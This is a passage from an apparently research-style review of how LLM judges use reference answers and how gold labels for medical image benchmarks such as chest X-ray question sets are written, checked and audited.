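| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised precision, the share of flagged sentences that contained an error, by 0.195. Adding the reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. The judge caught more of the errors with both texts than with the article alone (93% compared with 84%), but only because it flagged far more sentences.

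Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a true sentence may be missing from the reference summary. The judge then treats it as unsupported, even though it could have found the support in the article. The researchers suggest this happens because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not measure how the judge used each text. The result comes from one judge and one dataset, although two repeats gave almost the same figures.

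References helped when each question had only one right answer. On 500 pairs of correct and wrong answers from the HaluEval dataset, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with a supporting text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised accuracy by 0.051. The reference had an advantage partly because the correct answers repeated it. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the supporting text (85.0%).

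### A reference that made no difference

In a software-testing study, the reference had almost no effect. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write tests for known bugs. A good test fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. Of the agents' 1,255 attempts, 208 produced a test that met this standard and passed further checks. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read a record of each attempt and rated the quality of the work.

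The researchers used AUC to measure how well these ratings separated successes from failures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success is rated higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.728 with the record alone and 0.744 when it also saw the real fix for the bug, which served as the reference solution. That gain of 0.016 could be chance (95% interval −0.012 to 0.043). When the judge instead saw the result of running the new test on the faulty code, it scored 0.831, a gain of 0.103 over the record alone.

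That result reveals much of the answer. A test could succeed only if it had run and failed on the faulty code, which happened in 722 of the 1,255 attempts. Rating those 722 high and the rest low, without reading any of the records, would give an AUC of about 0.75, which is higher than the judge achieved by reading them. The increase in the judge's score therefore doesn't mean it got better at assessing the agents' work.

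The fix was much harder to use than a short reference answer, because the judge had to work out how a test would behave on the corrected code. A judge with the reference "right-sided pneumothorax" only has to notice that "left pneumothorax" is a different finding. The judge in this study was also rating how well the agent had worked, not whether the final test was correct. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether references help or harm the grading of short answers.

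This evidence is better suited to the question of disclosing verdicts. Yan and colleagues disclosed an accurate result, while Kapetanovic and colleagues disclosed random earlier scores, and both influenced the judges. The equivalent in a medical benchmark would be telling the judge that the candidate answer had failed an exact match. A judge meant to give a second opinion should not have that information.

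### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the type of task. A reference is enough to grade a question with one right answer, but when many answers are acceptable, a difference from the reference may not be an error. References can still help on such tasks, as they did for the judges that Yim and colleagues tested on skin and wound advice. Those judges got little from the photographs alone, so they lost little by relying on the references. In the news experiment, the judge had the full article and could use it well, so relying on the reference could lead it to neglect good evidence.

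By this reasoning, a judge that reads medical images poorly, as most still seem to, is unlikely to disregard much good evidence because it saw the reference answer. That risk is greater when the judge also has a written radiology report, and it will grow as judges get better at reading images.

The quality of the key determines which faults matter. If the key is complete and correct, a judge that follows it closely will make few mistakes. If the key is incomplete, that judge will reject correct answers, and a more capable judge can't fix this by comparing the texts more carefully. If the key is wrong, GPT-5 would mostly reproduce the error, while GPT-4o would often reject both the answer that matches the key and the correct one. Disagreement between a judge and the key could at least alert the benchmark's makers to a mistake.

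Stronger judges handle some of these problems better, but not all. GPT-5 almost always followed swapped references, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did so far more often than the ordinary version. Larger judges were not reliably better. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B dropped 30.4 points when references were randomly swapped, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B dropped only 23.7.

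The anchoring results are harder to explain by the judge's strength. A judge that already grades well has less to gain from a reference, which may be why GPT-5.4 benefited only on hard requests. But without the reference, QwQ-32B graded about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when both were given it, QwQ-32B improved while Gemini got worse. Evaluators can't predict a reference's effect from a judge's general ability, so they have to test each judge with and without the reference on answers that experts have marked. Newer models have superseded most of the judges in these studies, which is another reason to test.

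### What carries over to a radiograph

A text-only judge given the reference "right-sided pneumothorax" should easily reject "left pneumothorax", because it has no answer of its own for this patient that could conflict with the reference. In this respect the question resembles one about a fast-changing fact.

A judge is more likely to overrule the reference when a patient's anatomy is unusual. In people with dextrocardia, the heart lies mainly in the right side of the chest. If the question is which side the heart is on, the reference for such a patient is "right", but the usual answer is "left", so the judge might reject the answer of a model that read the image correctly. Benchmark makers value cases like this because a model can't answer them from general knowledge, so they should check the judge's verdicts on them by hand.

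Anchoring is the main concern with the answer "pneumothorax". A judge that has read "right-sided pneumothorax" may fail to notice that the answer doesn't give a side, much as Gemini overlooked the missing step in the cheese plan. FactForm has a category for answers that are less specific than the reference, and gives them 0.85 out of 1 when its factual note doesn't settle the matter. That score is too generous when the side determines where a doctor puts a drain, though it may be reasonable for general knowledge. Earlier graders with such categories also tended to give different results when the researchers ran them twice, so the benchmark's instructions should specify the exact score for an answer without a side.

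A strict judge that rejects "small right apical pneumothorax" penalizes the answer for including details that the reference leaves out. FactForm would count this answer as a match, because it is more specific than the reference and consistent with it. But a text-only judge following the same rule would also accept "large right basal pneumothorax", which puts the air at the bottom of the lung and is wrong for this patient. The judge needs the image or the radiology report to tell the two answers apart, since looking up facts from the question alone, as FactForm does, would find nothing about this patient on Wikipedia.

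Even when the judge has that evidence, it may rely on the reference instead and treat "small" and "apical" as made up because the reference doesn't mention them. *Teach-to-Reason* sensibly tells the judge to rely mainly on the report, but GPT-4o's response to the stricter prompt in *Judging Against the Reference* suggests that telling a judge which source to trust may only partly work.

The answer "air in the right pleural space" is the least likely of the four to cause trouble, if the judge knows the anatomy.

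The risk of displacement is greatest when the task is to describe the whole radiograph. One radiologist might mention an old, healed rib fracture, and another might leave it out because it doesn't affect treatment. If the reference report leaves it out, a judge may mark a model down for reporting a fracture that is plainly visible. To prevent this, the reference would have to list minor findings as well as important ones, or the instructions would have to require the judge to check any extra finding against the image before rejecting it.

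## How are gold answers to medical image questions written?

Benchmark makers get reference answers in four main ways. They ask clinicians to write them, have a language model extract them from radiology reports, compute them from experts' markings on the image, or take them from published cases. Each method relies on a different kind of evidence, which limits what benchmark makers can claim in the answer.

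### Four sources of truth

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist's reading of the image alone | That an expert sees the finding in this image | Whether the patient has the disease |
| The original radiology report | What a doctor who knew the patient's history thought worth reporting | Whether findings the doctor didn't mention are absent |
| A published teaching case | The diagnosis the case's authors settled on, often with evidence beyond the image | Whether the image alone is enough to reach it |
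| Biopsy, surgery or follow-up | What the patient turned out to have | Whether it was visible in this image on that day |

Biopsy, surgery and follow-up come closest to what a doctor wants to know, but they can make an unfair reference for an image question. For example, a CT scan taken an hour after a radiograph may show a thin layer of air that nobody could have seen on the radiograph. If the reference came from the CT, a model that read the radiograph correctly would be marked wrong. This kind of evidence also exists only for patients whose doctors had a reason to investigate further.

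The source of the gold answer may also affect a model's score. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave their diagnostic system, CaBot, referral letters for 72 patients with unexplained illnesses. Specialists had evaluated and diagnosed 26 of the patients, and CaBot named the diagnosis or the responsible gene in 50% of these cases. For the other 46, the reference was only a suggestion from a review of medical records, and CaBot matched it in 72%. The groups are small and contain different patients, so the gap may be due to chance. But a reference based on medical records may also be easier to match for a system that, like CaBot, works from written documents.

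### Why a report is not a label of the image

Hospitals hold millions of radiology reports, which makes them the cheapest source of reference answers. But a radiologist writes a report to answer a colleague's question about a patient, so its content depends on the question. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* that a normal chest X-ray could be reported as either "No acute cardiopulmonary process" or "No radiographic evidence for pneumonia".

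In MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with reports, radiologists explicitly ruled out a pneumothorax or fracture more often when the request had mentioned it. Among reports that didn't call a pneumothorax present or uncertain, 42.7% explicitly ruled one out when the request had mentioned it, compared with 9.1% when it had not. For fractures, the figures were 14.0% and 0.3%. So even when a colleague had asked about a pneumothorax, radiologists who didn't find one left it out of the report more than half the time.

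Radiologists also know things that the image doesn't show when they write a report. About 53% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports refer to an earlier scan. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model remove such references, turning "New large right pneumothorax" into "Large right pneumothorax", but about 30% of reports still contained one.

Earlier scans can change which findings a radiologist considers present. For *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 studies from CheXpert, another public chest X-ray collection. Five radiologists labelled the images without the reports, and the majority vote became the image label. Another radiologist labelled only each report's summary section, the Impression. In 65 studies, the report label was positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but the image label was negative. These reports often described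 a "decreased" or "trace residual" effusion, which the radiologists labelling the images without the earlier film didn't find clear enough to mark.

In 101 studies, by contrast, the image readers saw an enlarged heart that was missing from the report labels. Patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. In other cases, the radiologist had mentioned it in the more detailed Findings section but not in the Impression.

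Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*. Among 1,000 studies, image readers reported an enlarged heart in 121 and report readers in 37, but both groups reported one in only about 13. Two experts reviewed a selection of the disagreements and attributed most to findings that would not affect treatment, such as age-related changes in the spine or anything unchanged since the last scan.

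The most detailed comparison of image and report labels is in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026). The same two consultant radiologists labelled 650 images and, separately, the matching reports. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of the 794 positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the 618 positive report labels were negative in the images.

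Some of those gaps come from the image labels, because the consultants often disagreed about what they saw. Their kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. They agreed much better about what the reports stated, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.94. But report labels can be consistent and still not describe the image. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, the two sets of report labels had a kappa of 0.94 with each other and about 0.22 with the image labels.

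Labels also depend on which section of the radiology report they come from. In a sample from MIMIC-CXR, the average kappa between labels from the Findings and labels from the Impression of the same reports was 0.31.

These choices can change which model ranks first. Fytas and colleagues ranked the same models by image labels and by report labels. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.96. For atelectasis, the two rankings of the vision-language models further trained on chest X-rays were only weakly correlated, at 0.21.

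Extracting labels from the report text more accurately doesn't solve this. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to recheck the labels of CT-RATE, a large public set of chest CT scans. Radiologists who reviewed disputed labels mostly agreed with GPT-5.4's labels, but they also worked from the report text. The cleaned labels therefore match the reports better but may still be wrong about the scans.

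A report also covers a whole study, which may include several images. Most labelling methods assign labels to the whole study rather than to each image, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If an effusion is visible only in the side view, the frontal image still gets a positive label for it.

### What an unmentioned finding means

A radiologist can report a finding as present, report it as absent or not mention it. Benchmark makers often treat an unmentioned finding as absent, which produces wrong labels. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared CheXpert reports with radiologists' readings of the images. The reports left out 11.3% of the pleural effusions that the radiologists saw, 38.2% of the cases of atelectasis and 43.8% of the enlarged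 hearts. Among 81 cases with no effusion in the report, 16 had one on the image, so treating an unmentioned effusion as absent would have been wrong about one time in five.

An explicit negative may also rule out less than it seems to. Under the rules of *RadMatch* (2026), a method for comparing radiology reports finding by finding, "no consolidation" does not rule out a mass, a nodule, or a pocket of air such as a cyst, which looks dark on an X-ray, whereas consolidation looks white. By the same logic, it does not rule out a pneumothorax.

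Language models differ widely in how they treat an unmentioned finding. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues studied this in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (October 2026). One model filled in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest radiograph, often leaving some out. A checking model was then given the checklist, without the image, and classified whether it supported a sentence from a report.

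Suppose the checklist left out pleural effusion, and the sentence "No pleural effusion" agreed with the patient's label. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of such sentences, the medical model MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%. The rates for Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini were the lowest and highest of the eight checking models tested.

When the researchers marked every unmentioned finding as absent on the checklist, all the checking models except Gemma-3-4B accepted at least 97% of the correct negative sentences. But they also accepted about 90% or more of the negative sentences that contradicted the label. The models now agreed with one another because the checklist contained statements that nobody had verified.

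The change also affected how much the first model seemed to have learned from training. One checking model's estimate of the improvement rose from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points, and another's fell from 7.0 to 3.1. Neither shift was clear by itself, but the 6.2-point difference between them was (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). That difference remained when the researchers told both models that an unlisted finding was absent.

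The study's labels came from report text, so some sentences that contradicted a label may have described the image correctly. A model also generated the checklists, whereas a benchmark's references are supposed to be correct. But grading involves a similar choice when the reference is "right-sided pneumothorax" and the candidate answer adds "no pleural effusion". The reference doesn't mention effusions, so whether the answer passes may depend on which judge the evaluator picked.

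### Questions written by clinicians

VQA-RAD, from 2018, is an early example of a benchmark that clinicians wrote by hand. In *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) describe how they took 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen from MedPix teaching cases, one per patient. Fifteen volunteers, all medical students or doctors in further training, worked on them in two rounds:

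1. Each volunteer wrote questions and answers for at least 20 images, as if asking a colleague. The image alone had to be enough to answer the question, and there could be only one correct answer. Because the volunteers were still learning, they could also see captions that expert radiologists had reviewed.
2. Each then received another volunteer's images and questions, reworded the questions and answered them. This gave many of the questions a second answer, which the researchers could compare with the first.

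The researchers settled disputes about what an image showed by consulting the MedPix records and an expert radiologist. The dataset has 3,515 questions and took about 60 hours of specialists' time. Its reference answers come from the teaching case where the caption covered the point, and from a trainee's reading of the image where it did not.

Most answers are a single word, and how much detail an answer needs depends on the question. When Lau and colleagues marked models' answers by hand, "right lung" earned full credit for "where is the lesion?" but half a point for "which lobe is the lesion in?", where the reference was "right upper lobe". They note that a junior trainee might ask whether there is a pneumothorax, while a senior one might ask how large it is.

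*BPI-MVQA*, a study of a model for medical image questions, found that many VQA-RAD answers have the same meaning but different wording. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* reports that a radiologist reviewed all the reference answers in VQA-Med 2019, a later benchmark that also uses MedPix images.

Writing questions by hand is slow and depends on volunteers following instructions. Rabow and colleagues recruited 21 experts and asked each for ten problems, but only 11 complied, leaving 111 problems. Two team members inspected each problem. They also had to modify eight so that exact matching would work. This is a reason to list accepted wordings instead of adapting the questions to the grader.

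### Questions generated from reports

A language model can write far more questions than clinicians can. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to produce the roughly 696,000 multiple-choice questions in *ReXVQA* from the reports on 160,000 chest X-ray studies at four US health systems. GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points, then turned those into questions with four options. The researchers withheld the images to keep it from inventing findings. Automatic checks removed badly formatted questions and near-duplicates, and radiologists' comments led to twelve major revisions of the prompt.

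An early review of 120 questions found four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Share of the 120 questions |
|---|---|
| More than one correct answer | 10.8% |
| Unnecessary comparison with other scans | 6.7% |
| Doubtful clinical validity | 5.0% |
| Findings that were not in the report | 3.3% |

If no question had two faults, about a quarter of the sample was faulty. The most common fault was having more than one correct answer, and it mainly affected questions about which finding is absent, which make up more than a third of the benchmark. Suppose a report describes a right pneumothorax and rules out a pleural effusion, and the question asks which finding is absent: effusion, pneumothorax, rib fracture or pneumonia. The intended answer is effusion. But the radiologist may have left out rib fracture and pneumonia because the patient had neither, in which case three of the four options are correct.

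Comparisons are a fault because a model that receives one study cannot tell whether a pneumothorax has grown.

Pal and colleagues revised the prompts and checked the questions against the reports again. In a later study, radiology residents answered 300 questions and identified two errors. That is a large improvement, but the same rate across the whole benchmark would mean about 4,600 faulty questions. A separate check of 200 questions against the images found one mismatch.

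On 200 sampled cases, MedGemma agreed with the reference answers 83.8% of the time, and the best resident agreed 77.3% of the time. Pal and colleagues present this as AI surpassing human experts, but agreement with answers taken from reports is limited evidence of who reads X-rays better. The radiologists who wrote the reports may have known the patient's history and seen earlier scans, so a resident could read the image correctly and still disagree with the report. MedGemma may also have been better at predicting what radiologists write.

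### Answers computed from marked images

*CheXpercept*, by Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), bases its answers on outlines of the abnormal areas in chest X-rays. It has 10,400 questions about 2,100 images and covers seven conditions, including pneumonia, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. A model drew outlines on images from an existing collection.
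2. Six medical experts kept only the outlines that closely followed the abnormality. They also confirmed which images were free of it.
3. A program divided the lungs into 20 regions and calculated the answers from the outlines.
4. Each expert inspected a share of the finished questions and corrected any answer that did not fit their clinical judgment.

The rules in the third step define severity as the abnormal area divided by the total lung area, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. An abnormality is predominantly on one side if its area there is at least 1.5 times its area on the other side. If it covers 30 cm² of the right lung and 18 cm² of the left, the ratio is 1.67 and the answer is "predominantly right". If it covers only 26 cm² of the right lung, the ratio is 1.44 and neither side predominates.

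This makes the answers consistent and lets anyone check how they were derived. The cut-offs are still conventions, and a radiologist who has never seen them might reasonably call the second case mainly right-sided. A model should therefore be given the definition before it answers. "Severe" in this benchmark means that the affected area is large, which can be a poor guide to how ill a patient is.

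Choi and colleagues also word their questions to match what an image can establish. They ask whether any consolidation is visible, because that term describes the image itself. Diagnosing pneumonia requires information beyond the image, such as symptoms, so they ask whether the image shows any finding "suggestive of" pneumonia.

### Questions from published case conferences

Buckley and colleagues also built CPC-Bench, which draws on 7,102 case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In these conferences, a physician reasons aloud about a difficult case, and the article ends with the diagnosis. The benchmark has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. The gold answers for its image tasks come from different sources.

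In one task, the language model o4-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from the captions of published images. The captions, and therefore the reference answers, describe what each case's authors wanted readers to notice. Two physicians checked 50 of these questions and found one with two correct answers and two that were trivial, such as counting the arrows on an image. Because the sample was small, the share of all the questions with two correct answers could be as high as about 10%.

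Another task provides only the images and tables from a case and asks for a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses. The reference is the final diagnosis, which the researchers took from the last section of the article containing the word "diagnosis". That diagnosis is often well supported, but it may rest on tests and history that the model never receives, so a model could describe every image correctly and still miss it. In a related task using text, the model o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases after the first event in the patient's history and gained another 28 percentage points by the fifth.

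The cases also skew toward rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. Many have been public for decades, so models may have trained on them. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases, which makes memorization a less likely explanation for the scores.

### Rules for writing a reference answer

The faults in these benchmarks suggest seven rules for the person who writes the reference:

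1. **Ask one question that the image can answer.** "What abnormality does this radiograph show?" assumes that there is only one. The question shouldn't require an earlier scan or the patient's history unless the model receives them.
2. **State the anatomy and the side.** "Right" should mean the patient's right, which normally appears on the left of a frontal chest X-ray. If both sides are affected, the reference should list each, because one side may be worse or need different treatment.
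3. **Fix the level of detail in the question.** It is unfair to require a side or a lobe that the question did not ask for.
4. **List accepted synonyms.** The writer should also list misleading ones. "Collapsed lung" is a common name for a pneumothorax, but it can also mean atelectasis.
5. **Decide which broader and narrower answers to accept.** This requires the writer to record more detail than the question demands, so that a judge can check any extra detail in an answer.
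6. **List the findings an answer must include.** The writer should separately list what they looked for and did not see, so that the judge doesn't have to guess about unmentioned findings.
7. **List the errors that make an answer wrong,** even if the rest of it is correct.

### The pneumothorax question, rewritten

The original question did not ask for a side. The answer "pneumothorax" therefore deserved full credit by the standard Lau and colleagues applied to "right lung", even though the reference was "right-sided pneumothorax". Changing only the reference would not fix this, so the new version also changes the question.

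| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the main abnormality on this chest radiograph, and which side or sides of the patient's chest does it affect? |
| Source of truth | A radiologist's reading of this image |
| Reference answer | Right-sided pneumothorax |
| Must include | Pneumothorax, and the right side |
| Accepted wordings | "Air in the right pleural space", "right PTX" |
| Too broad or unclear | "Pneumothorax" without a side, "right lung abnormality", "collapsed right lung" |
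| Optional detail | Small, at the apex |
| Looked for and not seen | Left pneumothorax, pleural effusion, rib fracture |
| Makes an answer wrong | Naming the left side or both sides, contradicting the optional detail, or reporting a finding that the radiologist looked for and did not see |

The question asks about "side or sides" so that it doesn't reveal that only one is affected. If the four models had given the same answers to this question, the grades would be:

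| Candidate | Original reference | Rewritten reference | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumothorax" | depends on the prompt | wrong | It leaves out the side, which the question asks for |
| "left pneumothorax" | wrong | wrong | It names the wrong side |
| "air in the right pleural space" | right | right | It is an accepted wording |
| "small right apical pneumothorax" | depends on the prompt | right | Its extra detail matches the image |

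A text-only judge can now also reject "large right basal pneumothorax", because the reference records the size and position.

A reference can't cover every possible answer. If a model also reports an old collarbone fracture that this reference doesn't mention, the judge should flag the answer for someone who can look at the image.

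## How are gold answers checked, and how often are they wrong?

Published checks of medical datasets and question sets have found errors in anywhere from under 1% to about half of the labels examined. Much of that spread comes from what the checkers compared the labels with. They usually find few errors when they compare a label with the text or annotations behind it, but can find many when they read the image afresh. Experts also disagree about the same image, so some apparent label errors reflect uncertainty about what the image shows.

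### One reviewer

The simplest check is to have one expert review the questions. For *MediConfusion* (2024), a benchmark of paired medical image questions written by a language model, a radiologist scored every question from 1 to 10. A pair entered the benchmark only if both questions scored at least 5. A single reviewer can catch bad wording and obvious mistakes, but nobody checks for the reviewer's own errors. If the radiologist overlooks a small pneumothorax, for example, "no pneumothorax" becomes the gold answer.

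*MC-CXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, had an independent radiologist review 51 cases without seeing the first reader's ratings or any model's output. The radiologist confirmed the main label in 43 cases, found it equivocal in 6 and doubted it in 2. That makes 4% of the labels doubtful, or 16% counting the equivocal ones. With a sample this small, the true rate of doubtful labels could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

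A dataset can contain errors even when a check finds none. Two radiologists reviewed 100 of the roughly 17,500 question-answer pairs in *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025). They disagreed about seven, but rated all 100 acceptable after discussion. When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). For 100 pairs, that limit is 3%, which would mean more than 500 faulty pairs in the full dataset.

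### Several readers and a vote

Majority voting works well if readers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three readers misreads 10% of images. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 2.8% of images (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But all three readers may misread some images, for example when a rib hides the edge of a pneumothorax. If half of each reader's mistakes are on images like that, the majority is wrong on nearly 6% of images, and adding readers barely helps.

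The number of reviewers also matters when they vote to remove bad questions. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), which presents a family of medical vision-language models, removed a test question if at least two experts called it ambiguous. This removed three questions and left 105. Each question had two to four reviewers, so a question with two was removed only if both called it ambiguous. If each expert independently notices half of the ambiguous questions, this rule removes 25% of them with two reviewers and 69% with four.

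When two readers disagree, someone has to choose a rule for breaking the tie. Fytas and colleagues compared several rules with the decisions of a senior radiologist, who settled disagreements between their two consultants. Counting a finding as present if either consultant had marked it gave labels very close to the final ones, with a kappa of about 0.90 for both atelectasis and consolidation. Requiring both consultants to mark it gave a kappa of 0.21 for atelectasis and 0.57 for consolidation. The senior radiologist tended to side with whichever consultant had marked a finding, which suggests that the other had often missed it. But a senior radiologist who is quick to call findings present would produce the same pattern.

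### Settling disagreements by discussion

Adjudication can resolve disagreements that have little to do with what the readers saw in the image. The senior radiologist in that study noted that many disagreements arose because the consultants did not have the patient's history. Without it, one consultant might write "lung opacity", which describes any abnormally white area, while the other might choose the more specific "consolidation". A discussion can settle which term the benchmark should use.

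But the outcome depends on who takes part and how they decide between labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a panel regraded osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, using a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) on which 1 means doubtful. One radiologist and two radiology residents graded the images without seeing the public labels or each other's grades. They then met to discuss every image except those that all three had graded 0 or all three had graded 2 or above.

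Before discussion, the panel members' kappa on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, although 84% of their grades were within one step of each other. The panel had no fixed rule for combining three grades into one, and images with identical sets of grades sometimes received different final grades.

The public labels classed 25 of the 50 images as healthy, 25 as diseased and none as doubtful. The panel graded 23 of them as doubtful. It also moved five from healthy to diseased and none from diseased to healthy. The public labels may miss disease, or the panel may just have been stricter, since it graded more severely on average. Baltay and colleagues therefore describe their grades as a competing standard, not a demonstrated improvement.

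Whoever runs the panel must also decide what to do with cases that stay doubtful. Leaving them out is common but can distort the test. Without the 23 doubtful knees, 21 diseased and 6 healthy ones remained, so answering "diseased" every time would score 77.8%, exactly what the AI model in the study scored. A benchmark can instead give doubtful cases their own label, as long as models can answer "uncertain".

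### Checking against pathology or follow-up

A biopsy, a better scan or the later course of an illness can show that all the readers were wrong. But doctors investigate only some patients, so this check can make labels look more accurate than they are.

Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and the radiologist sees it on 80 of the radiographs. Doctors order a CT scan for 90% of those 80 patients, but for only 10% of the 20 whose radiographs seemed normal. CT confirms 72 cases the radiologist saw and 2 the radiologist missed. Among the patients who had a CT, the radiologist appears to have caught 97% of cases, when the true figure is 80%. To avoid this overestimate, researchers also have to follow up a random sample of the patients with negative labels.

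### REVEAL-CXR

REVEAL-CXR is a benchmark of 200 chest X-ray studies from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Its makers, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, recruited 17 specialists in heart and lung imaging from ten institutions in four countries. They built the benchmark in five steps:

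1. GPT-4o extracted abnormal findings from the reports on 13,735 unreleased studies. A smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched the findings to 12 labels, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and airspace opacity (a white area where something has filled the air spaces).
2. The researchers selected 1,000 studies, most of them with one to three suggested labels.
3. Three radiologists reviewed each study independently. They saw the images and the suggested labels, but not the original report or each other's answers, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". No radiologist could review more than 300 studies.
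4. The researchers kept the 381 studies that had received "Agree All" from at least two of the three.
5. They took all 123 of these that had a less common finding, added the 77 others with the most findings, and divided the 200 at random. They published 100, and the RSNA keeps the other 100 for testing models itself.

In the other 619 studies (62%), the majority did not fully accept the suggested labels. The researchers had combined "Agree Mostly" with "Disagree" because the radiologists did not use the two consistently. A study with three good labels and one debatable one could therefore count as a rejection, so the 62% is a share of studies and not of wrong labels.

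The kappa between individual radiologists and the majority was 0.622, which Wei and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. That seems generous, because each radiologist's own vote counts toward the majority. Three people voting by coin toss would each match the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

We can estimate how often two radiologists agreed from how often readers matched the majority. With three readers and two options, if readers match the majority a share *A* of the time, two readers match each other 2*A* − 1 of the time. Assuming that about half the votes were "Agree All", a kappa of 0.622 implies that *A* is 81%. Two radiologists then agreed on about 62% of studies, a kappa of only about 0.24.

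Agreement on individual findings was higher. Kappa was 0.48 for airspace opacity, 0.75 for pneumothorax and 0.81 for hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. These figures also compare each radiologist with a majority that includes them, though this overlap matters less for rare findings. The figures cover only the 681 studies for which the researchers could work out a majority list of findings, partly by having GPT-4o interpret the radiologists' comments. Radiologists who accepted the same suggested list automatically agreed on all 12 findings.

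The selection rule probably keeps out most wrong labels, but it also removes useful cases. Every gold answer is a list of suggestions that at least two of the three specialists accepted without changes. If all three noticed an effusion missing from the suggestions, the study was ineligible, even though its corrected label might have been the most reliable in the set. The benchmark therefore contains few cases where the report omitted something visible or where specialists disagree. Wei and colleagues argue that difficult cases are especially valuable for testing models, but their rule excludes many of them.

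### Do suggested labels anchor the experts?

Wei and colleagues showed radiologists the suggested labels to save time and reduce omissions. But a radiologist who reads "pleural effusion, cardiomegaly" may confirm those two findings and stop looking. The 619 rejections show that the radiologists did not accept everything, but not how many wrong suggestions they accepted. Measuring that would have required some radiologists to label the same studies without suggestions.

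In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of diagnostic reasoning, a language model drafted a structured template for each case, and physicians corrected 137 of the 211 drafts. The corrections suggest that the physicians reviewed the drafts carefully, but the count again leaves out any mistakes they missed.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, then to do it again two weeks later with an AI model's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the second estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. An expert who first said 40% and then saw the AI's 60% would typically end up a little below 50%. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

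The suggestions improved the experts' estimates overall, but about 7% of the time an expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after bad advice. The overall improvement may justify those errors in a clinic, but it justifies them less when making gold answers. If three readers see the same wrong suggestion, their mistakes are not independent, so the calculation that gave 2.8% no longer applies.

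Baltay and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 51 high-school students with no medical training. Each student judged a knee X-ray, then saw an AI model's answer and could change their own. The students changed 243 of 2,550 answers, or about 10%. By the public labels, 184 changes were improvements and 59 were mistakes. The model had learned from labels in the same public collection, so its advice moved the students towards those labels. Agreement with them rose more on the 23 knees that the expert panel found doubtful (7.7 percentage points) than on the rest (2.5 points).

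Suggestions can also make readers agree more without making them more accurate, so a rise in kappa isn't enough to justify using suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), people who sorted posts with suggestions agreed with each other more than people who worked without them. A separate comparison with known labels was needed to show that they were also more accurate.

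These experiments involved students, social media posts and estimates of cell percentages, so they don't show how strongly a chest radiologist would anchor on a list of findings. Benchmark makers can measure this by giving a random share of the images to readers who see no suggestions. They can also show the suggestions only after each reader has recorded their own findings, which still helps to catch omissions.

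### What audits of existing labels have found

An audit can only find errors that its evidence exposes.

| Evidence the auditor uses | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The annotations behind the question | Garbled questions, mismatched options | Wrong annotations |
| The radiology report | Findings that software misread or made up | Anything the report omits or gets wrong |
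| The image, with the label in view | Labels that plainly contradict the image | Wrong labels that look plausible |
| The image alone | Most visible errors | Findings that the new readers also miss |
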